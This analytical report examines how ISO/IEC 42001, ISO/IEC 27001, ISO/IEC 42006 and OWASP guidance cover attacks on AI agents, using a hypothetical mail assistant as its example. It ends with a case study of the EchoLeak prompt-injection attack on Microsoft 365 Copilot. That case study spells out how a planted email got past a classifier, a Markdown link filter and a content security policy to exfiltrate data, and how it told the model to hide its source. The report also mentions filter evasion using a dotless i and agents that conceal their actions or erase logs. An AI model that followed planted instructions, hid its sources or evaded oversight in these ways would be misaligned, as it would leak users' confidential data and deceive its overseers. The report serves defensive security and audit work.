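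Annex B of the standard gives guidance on each control, which the company must consider. The University of Edinburgh's lecture *Implementation of 42001* notes that this guidance consists mostly of "should" statements and that the life cycle controls "leave many details undefined". OWASP goes further and finds that the standard does not go into life cycle processes, such as how to train a model, keep track of its versions or validate it continuously. The standard's nine life cycle controls require a company to have such processes but leave it to work out what they contain. OWASP recommends a separate standard, ISO/IEC 5338, for the engineering.

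### Testing, monitoring and event logs

Control A.6.2.4 requires a company to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system, and to specify criteria for doing so. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its intended use. The company could meet the control by requiring that reviewers rate 95% of the assistant's summaries as accurate, without ever testing the assistant on planted emails.

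The requirement to state criteria can still help. Suppose the company writes into its specification that at most one planted email in a thousand may succeed. An auditor can then check whether anyone measured the rate, and whether the company released the product after missing its own target. Control 8.29 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires security testing, but neither it nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires such a number. ISO/IEC 42001 does give a careful company an obvious place to put one.

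Control A.6.2.6 covers operation. AvISO's *AI system operation and monitoring* quotes the minimum as "system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support". The consultant Thamer James reads the guidance as also covering security threats that emerge over time. When NIST compared the standard's final draft with its own AI framework, it paired this guidance with the safe retirement of AI systems, so a single control has to cover most of a product's working life. That breadth helps explain why OWASP rates the guidance as covering monitoring fully but at a high level of abstraction.

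For an agent, the weak point is the emphasis on performance. A hijacked assistant can forward a confidential message and still summarize the morning's mail accurately, so its performance figures would not change. Regular tests against a fixed set of examples have a similar limit. OWASP considers them effective at detecting lasting changes in a model, such as those caused by poisoned training data, but warns that they may miss an attack triggered only by a rare input.

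Control A.6.2.8, on event logs, is probably the most useful of the 38 for investigating an attack on an agent. According to AvISO's *AI system recording of event logs*, a company must decide at which stages to keep logs, and must at least keep them while the system is in use. The guidance suggests recording when people used the system, the data it worked on, and any outputs outside its intended range. The mail assistant's data are the emails, so a company that followed this suggestion could trace a false account number in the assistant's memory back to the email that planted it.

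The suggestion is optional, and a log of every email the assistant reads would create a second store of confidential mail that someone could steal. Recording unusual outputs would not help much with forwarded mail, since sending messages is within the assistant's intended range. OWASP recommends more specific records, including whose authority the agent acted under and whether a policy permitted each action. It also advises keeping them in tamper-evident storage that the agent cannot modify, since a hijacked agent could otherwise erase evidence of its actions.

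### Responsible use and suppliers

Objective A.9 requires processes and goals for responsible use, and requires that the system be used for its intended purpose. The intended-purpose requirement would apply if an employee began using the mail assistant to rank job applicants. It does little against a planted email, because the attacker makes the assistant read and send mail, which is its intended purpose.

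The guidance on goals, B.9.3, covers human oversight and decisions about autonomy. OWASP rates its coverage of oversight as partial because it omits "business logic", meaning automatic rules that stop an action regardless of what the model outputs or the user requests. OWASP gives the example of a car whose trunk stays shut while the car is moving, even if the driver seems to ask for it to be opened. A similar rule for the mail assistant might block any message to more than twenty recipients, or to an address the user has never written to.

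The omission matters because a company could satisfy A.9 with only a written instruction that users must review outgoing messages, and users who review many messages may start approving them without checking, a problem known as approval fatigue. OWASP recommends building the approval step into the infrastructure, so that an agent cannot proceed without it, and also testing the reviewers. A tester might send many harmless requests followed by a harmful one, or mark a request as urgent to see whether anybody still checks it.

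Objective A.10 is stronger because it requires a company to allocate responsibilities among itself, its suppliers and its customers, whereas the supplier controls in ISO/IEC 27001 mainly concern the companies it buys from. Many safeguards for agents depend on this allocation. If a provider cannot practically limit how often people query a model but its customer can, OWASP wants them to delegate that task clearly and document it. The software company and the model's host could likewise agree on who decides when the assistant moves to a new model. *ISO 42001*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists the standard's controls alongside practical measures that include pinning the model version. Pinning keeps a company on one version until it chooses to change, which prevents silent updates.

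### An impact assessment of the mail assistant

ISO/IEC 42001 differs most from ISO/IEC 27001 in its impact assessment. Clause 6.1.4 requires a company to assess how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The four controls under A.5 cover the assessment process, its documentation, and the effects on people and on society.

The software company would begin with the assistant's purpose and then list everyone the assistant might affect. The list would start with the users and include people who write to them without knowing that software will read the message, people mentioned in those messages, and the clients in the address book. For each group, the company would consider what could go wrong and how serious it would be. The results for the four threats might look like this.

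| Threat | What the assessment would probably raise | What it would leave to the security team |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | A stranger could obtain private mail about a client or employee | How a planted email steers the model, and how often it works |
| Exfiltration through outputs | A stranger could obtain private mail about a client or employee | The fact that displaying an image can send data out |
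| Memory poisoning | A customer could pay a fraudster while the real supplier goes unpaid | Who can write to the memory, and how to trace an entry |
| Tool misuse | Hundreds of clients could receive an internal discussion | Limits on recipients and on messages per hour |

The assessment handles tool misuse best, because people can see without understanding attacks that an assistant with access to the whole address book might write to every client in it. Under ISO/IEC 27001, harm to those clients counts mainly through its effect on the company. In this assessment it counts in its own right, and may justify a limit on recipients that the head of product would otherwise have rejected as a nuisance. The assessment is also the right place to consider the harm from a contract that the assistant accepts on bad terms.

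An impact assessment does worst with exfiltration through outputs. A team can consider who might suffer from a leak without discovering that an image address can carry the text of an email. Finding that route takes threat modelling, in which engineers go through a system part by part and look for ways to attack it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, presents threat modelling as a complement to the impact assessments in ISO/IEC 42001. Its example uses STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack. The sample entry for spoofing, or pretending to be someone else, describes a person with a fake identity who uses an AI system to write phishing emails. That attacker uses the system directly, so the company would have to extend the example to cover someone who attacks its assistant through a planted email without ever logging in.

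Whether clause 6.1.4 covers planted emails depends on the meaning of "foreseeable misuse". Safety engineers normally use the phrase for people using a product in ways its maker didn't intend, such as standing on a chair. On that reading, the clause doesn't cover planted emails, because the sender isn't using the assistant. A broader reading includes anyone who makes the system do harm, and planted emails are foreseeable after years of public warnings. The broader reading fits the clause's purpose better, since the person whose mail leaks suffers the same harm whether a user or an outsider caused it. But an auditor would have trouble proving a nonconformity from that phrase alone if the assessment covered only misuse by users.

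### Whether ISO/IEC 42001 leaves security to ISO/IEC 27001

One criticism is that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves technical security to ISO/IEC 27001, which has no controls specific to AI, so neither standard covers agents. The claim about ISO/IEC 42001 is roughly right. Its Annex A has no controls on access rights, network boundaries or software flaws, and OWASP's *Development-time threats* notes that the standard's guidance on data mentions security risks during development only briefly. ISO expects companies to combine ISO/IEC 42001 with other standards.

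A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without one for ISO/IEC 27001, in which case perhaps no certifier has examined its access controls. ISO/IEC 42001 also puts less emphasis on finding security risks. ISO/IEC 27001 ties risk assessment to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, whereas clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 ties it to the company's own AI objectives. If those objectives concern accuracy and fairness, a company could overlook planted emails and still have followed the clause fairly closely.

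The second part of the criticism is right about the wording, but it proves less than it seems to. A read-only mailbox limits what a hijacked assistant can do, even though the controls on access rights never mention AI. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, argues that general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 can reduce some AI risks because AI is essentially software, provided that companies get specific guidance on applying them. It adds that this approach has limits.

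Assessments of what ISO/IEC 42001 covers differ widely. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an unsigned reference page, compares the standard with ten risks that OWASP lists for agents. It finds partial coverage of data disclosure and no coverage of the other nine. That is too harsh, at least for the supply chain, since A.10 is plainly relevant there. By contrast, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) presents a set of technical safeguards for agents as "a concrete profile of ISO/IEC 42001". For instance, it treats running tool servers in isolation, with restricted network access, as an application of A.4's controls on resources.

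Those controls require a company to document its tools and computers. A company that accurately documented that its tool servers could reach the whole internet would meet them. The paper's mapping therefore shows that a company with strong safeguards can match them to the standard's controls, which helps it prepare for an audit. The mapping does not show that the standard would lead another company to adopt those safeguards.

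Holding both certificates does more than holding either alone, because the company has to consider access rights as well as harm to outsiders. But neither standard's Annex A requires the company to measure how often a planted email succeeds against its agent, or to keep that rate below any particular level.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

The quality of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit depends heavily on who conducts it. ISO published its rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025, after the first accredited certificates had been issued. The introduction to that standard, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), lists information and cyber security, and the validation and verification of algorithms, among the matters an AI management system involves.

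Some of the rules protect the certifier's independence. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not recommend specific solutions for their AI systems. It may point out room for improvement, so an auditor who thinks the mail filter is weak can write that down, but she can't suggest a better one. The certifier also may not conduct a client's internal audits under another name, such as "inspection" or "assessment". Before selling the same client an attack test, it would have to establish that the test did not fall under this ban.

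The certifier must carry insurance, or have an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to the client's turnover. This covers damage from the client's failure to meet its organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, so ISO specifies that it is not product liability cover. A customer whose mail leaked could not treat it as a guarantee of the assistant.

The rules on auditors' competence are fairly demanding. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form India's accreditation board uses to check certifiers against the rules, reproduces many of them. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and the principles of auditing. Together, the audit team must know all the controls in Annex A and how companies implement them, though its members may divide the technical knowledge of the client's activity among themselves.

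The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. If several hundred clients had received an internal discussion, the auditors should be able to trace the problem to the missing limit on recipients, and then to the impact assessment that omitted such a limit.

A certifier can define the technical expertise it needs by field, such as natural language processing, by application, such as fraud detection, or by both. For the mail assistant, it might reasonably choose a specialist in language processing. That specialist may know less about what happens when a model can send mail than about how models produce text, so a buyer has reason to ask how the certifier defined the expertise it needed. An auditor who knew both subjects could ask why all fifty of the company's test emails came from a public collection. If the company had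 promised a stricter test in its own criteria, she could record a nonconformity against A.6.2.4.

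## OWASP guidance: what it names and whether it can be audited

The two ISO standards contain few hard questions that an auditor could ask a company about its agent. OWASP's documents are a more likely source, because they are free and describe attacks on agents directly. OWASP is a foundation, so its publications have no legal force. But according to Respan, a company that sells tools for testing LLM applications, auditors and large buyers treat OWASP's lists as a baseline.

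### How OWASP made its three main documents

The Top 10 for LLM Applications first appeared in 2023, and OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. The list treats the model as one component of an application. A separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covers the risks that arise once a model can call tools, keep a memory and trigger events in other systems. OWASP (2025) published it on 9 December 2025. Many incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists, so OWASP advises companies to read both.

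The agentic list took more than a year to prepare. In its press release, OWASP (2025) credits over 100 contributors and a review board that included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Many of the other contributors work for companies that sell protection for agents. They know the attacks well, but they also gain when buyers worry about those attacks, so it helps that people from public bodies reviewed the list.

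The AI Exchange, the source of most of the verdicts on ISO controls in the previous two sections, is closer to a handbook. Rob van der Veer, a specialist in security standards, started it in October 2022. According to OWASP, it now has more than 170 authors and over 300 pages, and covers every kind of AI, including expert systems. The project has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, ISO's new guidance on threats to AI, and another 70 to a draft European security standard for the AI Act. Its criticisms of ISO's coverage therefore come from people who are helping ISO fill the gaps, and who are well informed but not fully independent.

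OWASP updates the AI Exchange continuously instead of issuing editions, so a company whose policy is to follow the Exchange has committed to a text that may change next week. OWASP also offers a PDF snapshot, but an auditor would need to know which snapshot the company meant.

### The ten agentic risks

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarises the ten risks and names a real incident for six of them. The last column of the table below relates each risk to the four threats to the mail assistant; OWASP does not make this comparison.

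| Risk | What happens | Which of the four threats it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions replace the user's aim | Indirect prompt injection, and the exfiltration that may follow |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | An agent does damage with legitimate tools | Tool misuse |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent act far beyond its intended role | None directly, but it makes all four worse |
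| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker tampers with a component that the agent loads while running | Indirect prompt injection, if the component carries instructions |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads an agent to run an attacker's code | Tool misuse, where the agent has a tool for running code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted content changes behaviour long after the first contact | Memory poisoning |
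| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems and grows | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action | None directly, but it weakens approval as a safeguard |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent conceals things or pursues aims of its own | Tool misuse without an attacker |

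Three of the four threats match entries on the list fairly clearly. The fourth, exfiltration through outputs, appears only as a consequence of ASI01. A company following the list could take ASI01 to be about planted text, filter incoming mail, and never check whether the assistant's window loads images from unknown servers.

The LLM list is more helpful here. Its second entry, Sensitive Information Disclosure, covers confidential data that leaves through any unauthorised channel, including tool-call arguments, logs and records of the model's reasoning. The image address also fits the tenth entry, Improper Output Handling, because the assistant's window acts on the model's output without checking it. That entry fell from fifth place, the largest drop in the 2026 ranking, so a company that concentrates on the top half of the list might not get to it.

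ASI09 covers more than approval fatigue. Even a user who reads every message carefully can make the wrong decision if the hijacked assistant describes the forwarded passwords as "the file your accountant asked for". The approval screen should therefore show the actual recipient and attachments instead of the assistant's description of them.

### How incident data entered the 2026 ranking

Until 2026, OWASP ranked the LLM list entirely by a vote among practitioners. For the new edition, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that the team built classifiers to process the records and that 6,639 had enough detail to be categorized. The vote still determines three quarters of the ranking, and the incidents determine the rest. OWASP gave the incidents a low weight so that a single year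 of imperfect data could not overturn the practitioners' judgement.

OWASP again ranked prompt injection first, although it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the incident count cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if victims rarely noticed the attack, or if they reported the stolen data without finding the email that caused the theft. Under any of these explanations, a low count is a poor reason for a company to mark planted emails as "unlikely" in its risk register.

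Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and it ended up seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the project's leaders, who write that such disagreements "taught us more than the agreements did". For an agent, a wrong answer matters most when a later step relies on it. If the mail assistant misreads the amount on an invoice and then drafts the payment, no attacker is involved and every component has worked as designed.

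Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, and both the vote and the incidents supported the higher ranking. The entry covers damage that an application lets a model do, whatever caused the model to go wrong. It includes both an assistant that misunderstands the word "everyone" and one that obeys a planted email. OWASP names three root causes. An agent may have functions it doesn't need, such as a tool for sending mail when its job is only to read it. It may have excessive permissions, such as an account that opens every mailbox in the company. Or it may have too much autonomy, so that it sends messages nobody has confirmed.

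OWASP also broadened its System Prompt Leakage entry, which covered the exposure of a developer's standing instructions, and renamed it Hidden Context Exposure. It now covers anything the application puts into the model's context without showing it to the user, such as retrieved internal policies or technical descriptions of its tools. For example, an attacker who learns that the assistant can send up to twenty messages without approval can keep requests within that limit. OWASP has long held that developers should never treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it to enforce security.

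### What happens to a control mapping when the numbers change

Many companies keep a table that matches each OWASP risk to the controls that address it, and reuse it for audits and customers' questionnaires. The table identifies each risk by its position in OWASP's ranking, so a new ranking changes what most of the identifiers mean.

| Identifier | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
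| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

Suppose the software company filled in its table in 2025 and wrote "user approves each message; at most twenty messages an hour" beside LLM06. In October 2026 a customer asks how the company deals with LLM06, meaning Unbounded Consumption, in which an attacker runs up enormous computing bills or overloads the service. The company sends its old answer. The customer may well accept it, because a limit on messages seems relevant to consumption, but the limit would not stop anyone from making the assistant summarise a 900-page attachment over and over.

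OWASP's full identifiers include the year, as in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, and the mistake arises when people leave it out. Adding the year prevents the confusion, but bringing an old table up to date still requires someone to reread the entries. A company that simply moved its evidence from LLM07:2025 to LLM08:2026 would have shown that it protects its system prompt, but would still have no evidence about retrieved policies or tool descriptions.

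### Seven layers against prompt injection

The OWASP AI Exchange arranges its defences against prompt injection in seven layers and describes the flaws in nearly all of them, which is unusual for guidance of this kind. The table applies the layers to the mail assistant.

| Layer | For the mail assistant | Flaw that OWASP states |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model alignment | Training and standing instructions tell the model to resist manipulation | Models remain easy to mislead |
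| 2. Input and output handling | Filters look for planted instructions in mail and suspicious addresses in answers | People keep finding ways around filters, which also block harmless text |
| 3. Human oversight | The user approves each outgoing message | It is slow and costly; people lack context and tire of approving |
| 4. Automated oversight | A rule stops the assistant when it tries to send a thousand messages | It reacts only after the behaviour has started |
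| 5. User-based least privilege | The assistant can open only its user's mailbox | Users often have far more rights than an agent needs |
| 6. Intent-based least privilege | An assistant that only summarises can read mail but not send it | The company may not know the task in advance, so it grants too much |
| 7. Just-in-time authorisation | The assistant loses the right to send once it has opened mail from outside | None |

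The first two layers make a successful attack less likely. OWASP advises companies to assume that some attacks will get through them, and to use the other five to limit the damage. In OWASP's example of a second-layer filter failing, a server configured for Turkish converts "IGNORE" to lower case, which can produce a word with a dotless i that a filter searching for "ignore" will not recognise. A programmer can fix that flaw quickly, but a filter that handles every alphabet correctly can still miss an attack phrased as a polite request to copy in the new auditors.

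The seventh layer has at least one practical flaw that OWASP does not state. A mail assistant opens messages from outside in nearly every session, so this rule would almost never let it send anything. The company would probably let users restore permission to send with a click, which would bring back the weakness of the third layer. The company would also have to decide whether a stranger's email still counts as outside content after a colleague forwards it.

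OWASP's guide also recommends CaMeL, a finer-grained method that labels individual pieces of data and uses policies to restrict where each piece may go. With suitable policies, text from a stranger's email could appear in a summary but not supply the address for an outgoing message. The assistant could then keep sending mail after reading the newsletter.

Layers five to seven limit the rights a company grants the agent, so they rarely stop data exfiltration through an image URL. To stop it, the company depends mostly on the second layer, unless it treats loading an image as an action that needs permission.

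### Why a list of risks is not a certificate

A vendor can write "aligned with the OWASP Top 10" on its sales page without anybody having checked. An ISO certificate covers a stated scope, and an accredited certifier has decided that the company meets the requirements. An OWASP list has no such scope, because it concerns LLM applications in general rather than a particular company's product. It also has no pass mark, so nobody can say whether a company that limits its assistant's permissions but still lets it send mail unapproved has dealt with Excessive Agency or only reduced it. OWASP has no accredited auditors to make that judgement. Other organisations issue the HITRUST and AIUC-1 certificates for AI systems.

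OWASP describes top 10 lists as mainly for awareness and notes that the LLM list is intentionally incomplete. When it launched the agentic list, it also announced an "Adoption Challenge" for companies. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the challenge will offer recognition and certification, but their announcement gives no criteria for earning either.

The missing scope also causes problems when a company hires testers. Respan, which sells such testing, points out that a tester who can only converse with an agent cannot examine its supply chain or its model's training data. It advises reporting those categories as untested. Marking them as passed would give the buyer false assurance.

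An ISO auditor can still use the OWASP lists to question a company's risk assessment. She cannot record a nonconformity because the company ignored ASI06 (memory poisoning), since neither ISO standard mentions it, but she can ask how the assessment dealt with that risk. If the company has no answer, the assessment may be incomplete.

### Requirements that somebody can test

OWASP refers people to its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) for audits. It describes the AISVS as a catalogue of testable requirements, modelled on an older standard for web applications. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Several chapters deal directly with agents, including those on memory, on orchestration and agentic security, and on the Model Context Protocol.

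Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure, where a company should expect sophisticated attackers. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in production. The mail assistant handles other people's personal data, so it should meet at least Level 2.

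AISVS leaves governance to ISO/IEC 42001 and similar frameworks, and does not cover how to assess risk. It is specific roughly where the ISO standards are vague, so a company can combine them. To give an ISO auditor something specific to check, the software company could list selected AISVS requirements in its Statement of Applicability, since ISO/IEC 27001 allows controls from any source. It could also make "meets Level 2 of AISVS 1.0" one of its criteria for validating the assistant under ISO/IEC 42001.

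Beard, who works for the assurance company LRQA, welcomes the standard in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* as a practical and testable way to verify that companies build and run AI systems securely. But OWASP's own description does not limit who can do the verifying. Developers can use the requirements as a checklist while they design a product, and outside specialists can use them in a penetration test. When a vendor says its product meets Level 2, a buyer should ask who verified it.

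### One requirement as an audit test

Requirement C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." This means the company must replace the keys and passwords its agent uses to identify itself on a set schedule. OWASP recommends citing the requirement as v1.0-C9.4.3, because C9.4.3 may refer to a different requirement in a later version. OWASP also locks each version after release, so an auditor can always find the wording that applied.

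To test the mail assistant, the auditor first needs a complete list of its credentials. Suppose the company names four: a token for the mail server, a key for the model's host, a password for the database of saved notes and a key for the calendar. She compares the list with the assistant's configuration and its record of network connections, since a forgotten credential is probably the oldest. She then asks for the replacement schedule, which is every 90 days. Because there are only four credentials, she checks them all, looking up when the company issued each one over the past year. The company replaced three on time, but the assistant fails because the database password is fourteen months old.

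She should also check whether the old credentials still work. With the company's permission, she presents the previous mail token to the server, which should reject it. If the server accepts it, anyone who stole that token in the spring can still read the mail, even though the records show the company replaced it on schedule.

A second auditor who repeated these steps would almost certainly get the same result, so this is a good test. But under this wording, a company with a defined schedule of replacing its keys once every ten years could pass, so the auditor should report the interval along with the result.

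Replacing credentials defends against theft but not against a planted email, because a hijacked assistant presents its current, valid token. A test of resistance to planted emails takes much more work to specify. The auditor must decide which emails to send, how many times to send each one, what attack success rate is tolerable, and whether testers may rewrite an email after seeing it fail. Two competent auditors could choose differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same assistant.

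### Controlling the action instead of the text

The Agent Control Standard avoids some of this difficulty by dealing with what an agent does. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms provide hooks, which are points where other software can intervene, and how a company can use them to enforce safety policies while the agent runs. It is meant to let a company write a policy once and use it on different platforms.

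The idea follows from advice OWASP was already giving in 2025, that the systems an agent calls, rather than the model, should determine whether an action is allowed. Companies already have general-purpose policy engines for such decisions. Microsoft notes that these engines give consistent answers but don't specify when in an agent's loop to apply them. Hooks let the platform run the check at a set point in the loop. Just before the mail assistant sends a message, for example, the platform could pass the list of recipients to a policy that enforces the limit of twenty.

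An auditor could test that policy by having the assistant's program request a message to twenty-one people. She would not need to write an email that tricks the model, because the policy depends only on the number of recipients, whatever led the model to choose them. One refusal is therefore good evidence that the next such request will also be refused, unlike one blocked email.

The standard is new. Pillar Security, which contributed to version 0.1.0, describes a small mandatory core with optional layers, such as keeping a live inventory of components and tracking where data came from. So two products could both conform while offering very different protection. Business Wire reports that no single company owns the specification, although two of its coordinators work for Zenity, which sells security for agents. The name could also cause confusion because Microsoft has published an Agent Control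 Specification with the same initials.

Even full conformity would show only that a company can enforce policies on its agent. A platform with every hook in place could still run a policy that permits everything, so the company also has to write sensible policies. The policies govern only actions that pass through a hook, and loading an image may not pass through one.

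## EchoLeak: one email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Copilot searches a user's mail, files and chats to answer questions. Aim showed that a stranger could email an employee and later receive text from the employee's confidential documents, which was sent out when an image loaded. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

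Aim named the attack EchoLeak. The flaw it exploited is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Auditors examined Copilot under ISO/IEC 27001 while the flaw was still unfixed, and their report shows what they examined.

### How the email got the data out

Copilot answers a question by first searching the user's mail and files for relevant passages and adding them to the model's context. The attacker's email therefore had to turn up in a search whose wording the attacker could not predict. Simon Willison, a programmer who has long written about prompt injection, explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) that the researchers filled the email with passages on subjects employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and put the planted instructions beside each one.

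The next obstacle was a classifier, a separate model that Microsoft used to detect planted instructions before they reached Copilot. The researchers got past it by writing the email as if to its human recipient. The email never mentioned Copilot or AI, so it resembled ordinary office mail.

The instructions told Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had anticipated this too and made Copilot remove links to outside sites, but the filter caught only one of the two ways to write a link in Markdown, the simple notation Copilot uses to format its answers. It caught the common form, in which the address comes directly after the link text, but missed the form in which the text uses a label to refer to an address at the end, much like a footnote.

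The user still had to click a link, whereas an image loads automatically. Markdown images have the same two forms as links, and the filter missed the second form for images too.

The last remaining defence was the content security policy, which tells the browser which sites a page may load images from. It blocked the attacker's server but allowed Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch content from any outside address included in a request. The browser requested the image through that service, which forwarded the request to the attacker's server with the confidential text in the address.

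The email also asked its "recipient" never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not name it as a source. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) note that the user would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from an AI system in production, although the theft they describe was a demonstration by researchers. Willison was less surprised, having seen the same basic attack in "a dozen different products already". The new element was that the attack needed no click, though in Reddy and Gujral's account the user still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

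### Report, fix and severity

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May, and Aim published its research on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the time Microsoft took was on the "(very) high side". He said this was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

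GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record with added data, gives two severity scores on a scale of 0 to 10. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both scores are based on an attacker needing no account and no action by the user, and on a high threat to confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher mainly because the company judged that the harm could spread beyond the vulnerable component.

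Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also recorded no exploitation. Customers would have struggled to check this because an attack left little more than a broken image on the screen, and the outgoing request could come from Microsoft's own servers. Microsoft's claim therefore depends largely on its own records, but no public evidence contradicts it.

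### Certificates that covered Copilot while the flaw was open

BSI audited Microsoft 365 from 24 to 28 February 2025, after Aim's report and before Microsoft's first attempt at a fix. *Assessment Report* (Read, 2025), BSI's account of the audit, records that Microsoft had added Copilot to the services in scope since the previous assessment. The auditors found no nonconformities and recommended that certification continue.

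A buyer could easily have missed that Copilot was covered. A version of Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 27001 overview* that still links to the 2024 audit report omits Copilot from its list of services in scope, but an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site lists ISO 27001 among Copilot's certifications. The audit report is better evidence than either because it records the change of scope and the date of the visit.

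The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is easier to trace. Bell (2025) announced it on 25 March 2025 in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* and named the certifier as Mastermind, which has American accreditation. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* confirms that its scope is Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Copilot was therefore within the scope of both certificates for at least five weeks, from 25 March until the final fix in May, while Microsoft knew of a flaw that it would later rate critical.

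The dates do not support a similar statement about SOC 2. *Staying Ahead of Compliance* (georgerozo, 2025), an August 2025 post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, mentions Copilot's inclusion in Type 1 audits but does not date them. Microsoft planned Type 2 coverage for 2026.

### What the auditors looked at

The Copilot section of BSI's report is less than a page long. It lists five components as evidence, including the chat service, the system that coordinates Copilot's work and the connection to the language model. According to the report, the auditors tested Copilot's "system flows" from the office programs and from the chat window. They seem to have traced a request and the user's access token from one service to the next. They concluded that these flows meet the same requirements as the rest of Microsoft 365. The section does not mention planted instructions.

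The auditors had little time to go deeper. The ISO/IEC 27001 part of the visit took two and a half days and also covered Exchange, Teams, SharePoint and Windows 365. Certifiers base the length of an audit largely on the number of people in scope, which the report gives as 26.

According to Microsoft, the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate involved more technical work. Bell (2025) writes in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI* that the accounting firm EY assessed Copilot against the standard. The assessment covered classifiers, standing instructions and Microsoft's simulations of harm, including jailbreak attempts, in which someone tries to talk a model out of its rules. Bell writes that EY "validated the technical robustness" of these safeguards.

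Bell published this in September 2025, three months after Aim showed how to get past one of Copilot's classifiers. The two accounts can both be true, because Bell does not identify the classifiers EY examined or give any success rates. A safeguard may also withstand the usual jailbreaks and still miss an email written to look harmless. A buyer who read only the word "validated" would not know which attacks the evaluators had tried.

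### The attack control by control

Copilot was within the certification's scope, so scope does not explain this failure. Microsoft had also recognized the risk and built a classifier, a link filter and a content security policy, all sensible treatments for planted instructions and the leaks they cause. Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to treat the risks it identifies, and in that sense Microsoft had complied. The table lists the controls relevant to each step of the attack.

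| Step | Control | State of the safeguard | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email enters the same context as internal files | 8.3, access restriction | Copilot read only what its user could read | No control requires the two to be kept apart |
| The classifier passes the email | 8.29, security testing | In place, but beaten by a change of wording | The audit does not test whether it works |
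| The address survives in the answer | 8.26, application security requirements; 8.29 | The filter recognised one of two notations | The audit does not test whether it works |
| The browser loads the image | 8.12, data leakage prevention | A list of permitted sites | The control exists only in general words |
| Teams fetches the attacker's address | 8.12, 8.26, 8.29 | The list included a service that fetches from anywhere | The audit does not test whether it works |
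| Copilot omits the email from its sources | 8.16, monitoring | The user saw nothing that pointed to the email | The control exists only in general words |

Access control worked as designed. Copilot can read what its user can read, and it opened only files that the employee was entitled to open. Heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out that even one employee's data may include sensitive material. An auditor who checked every permission in the company would have found nothing wrong and would not have prevented the leak.

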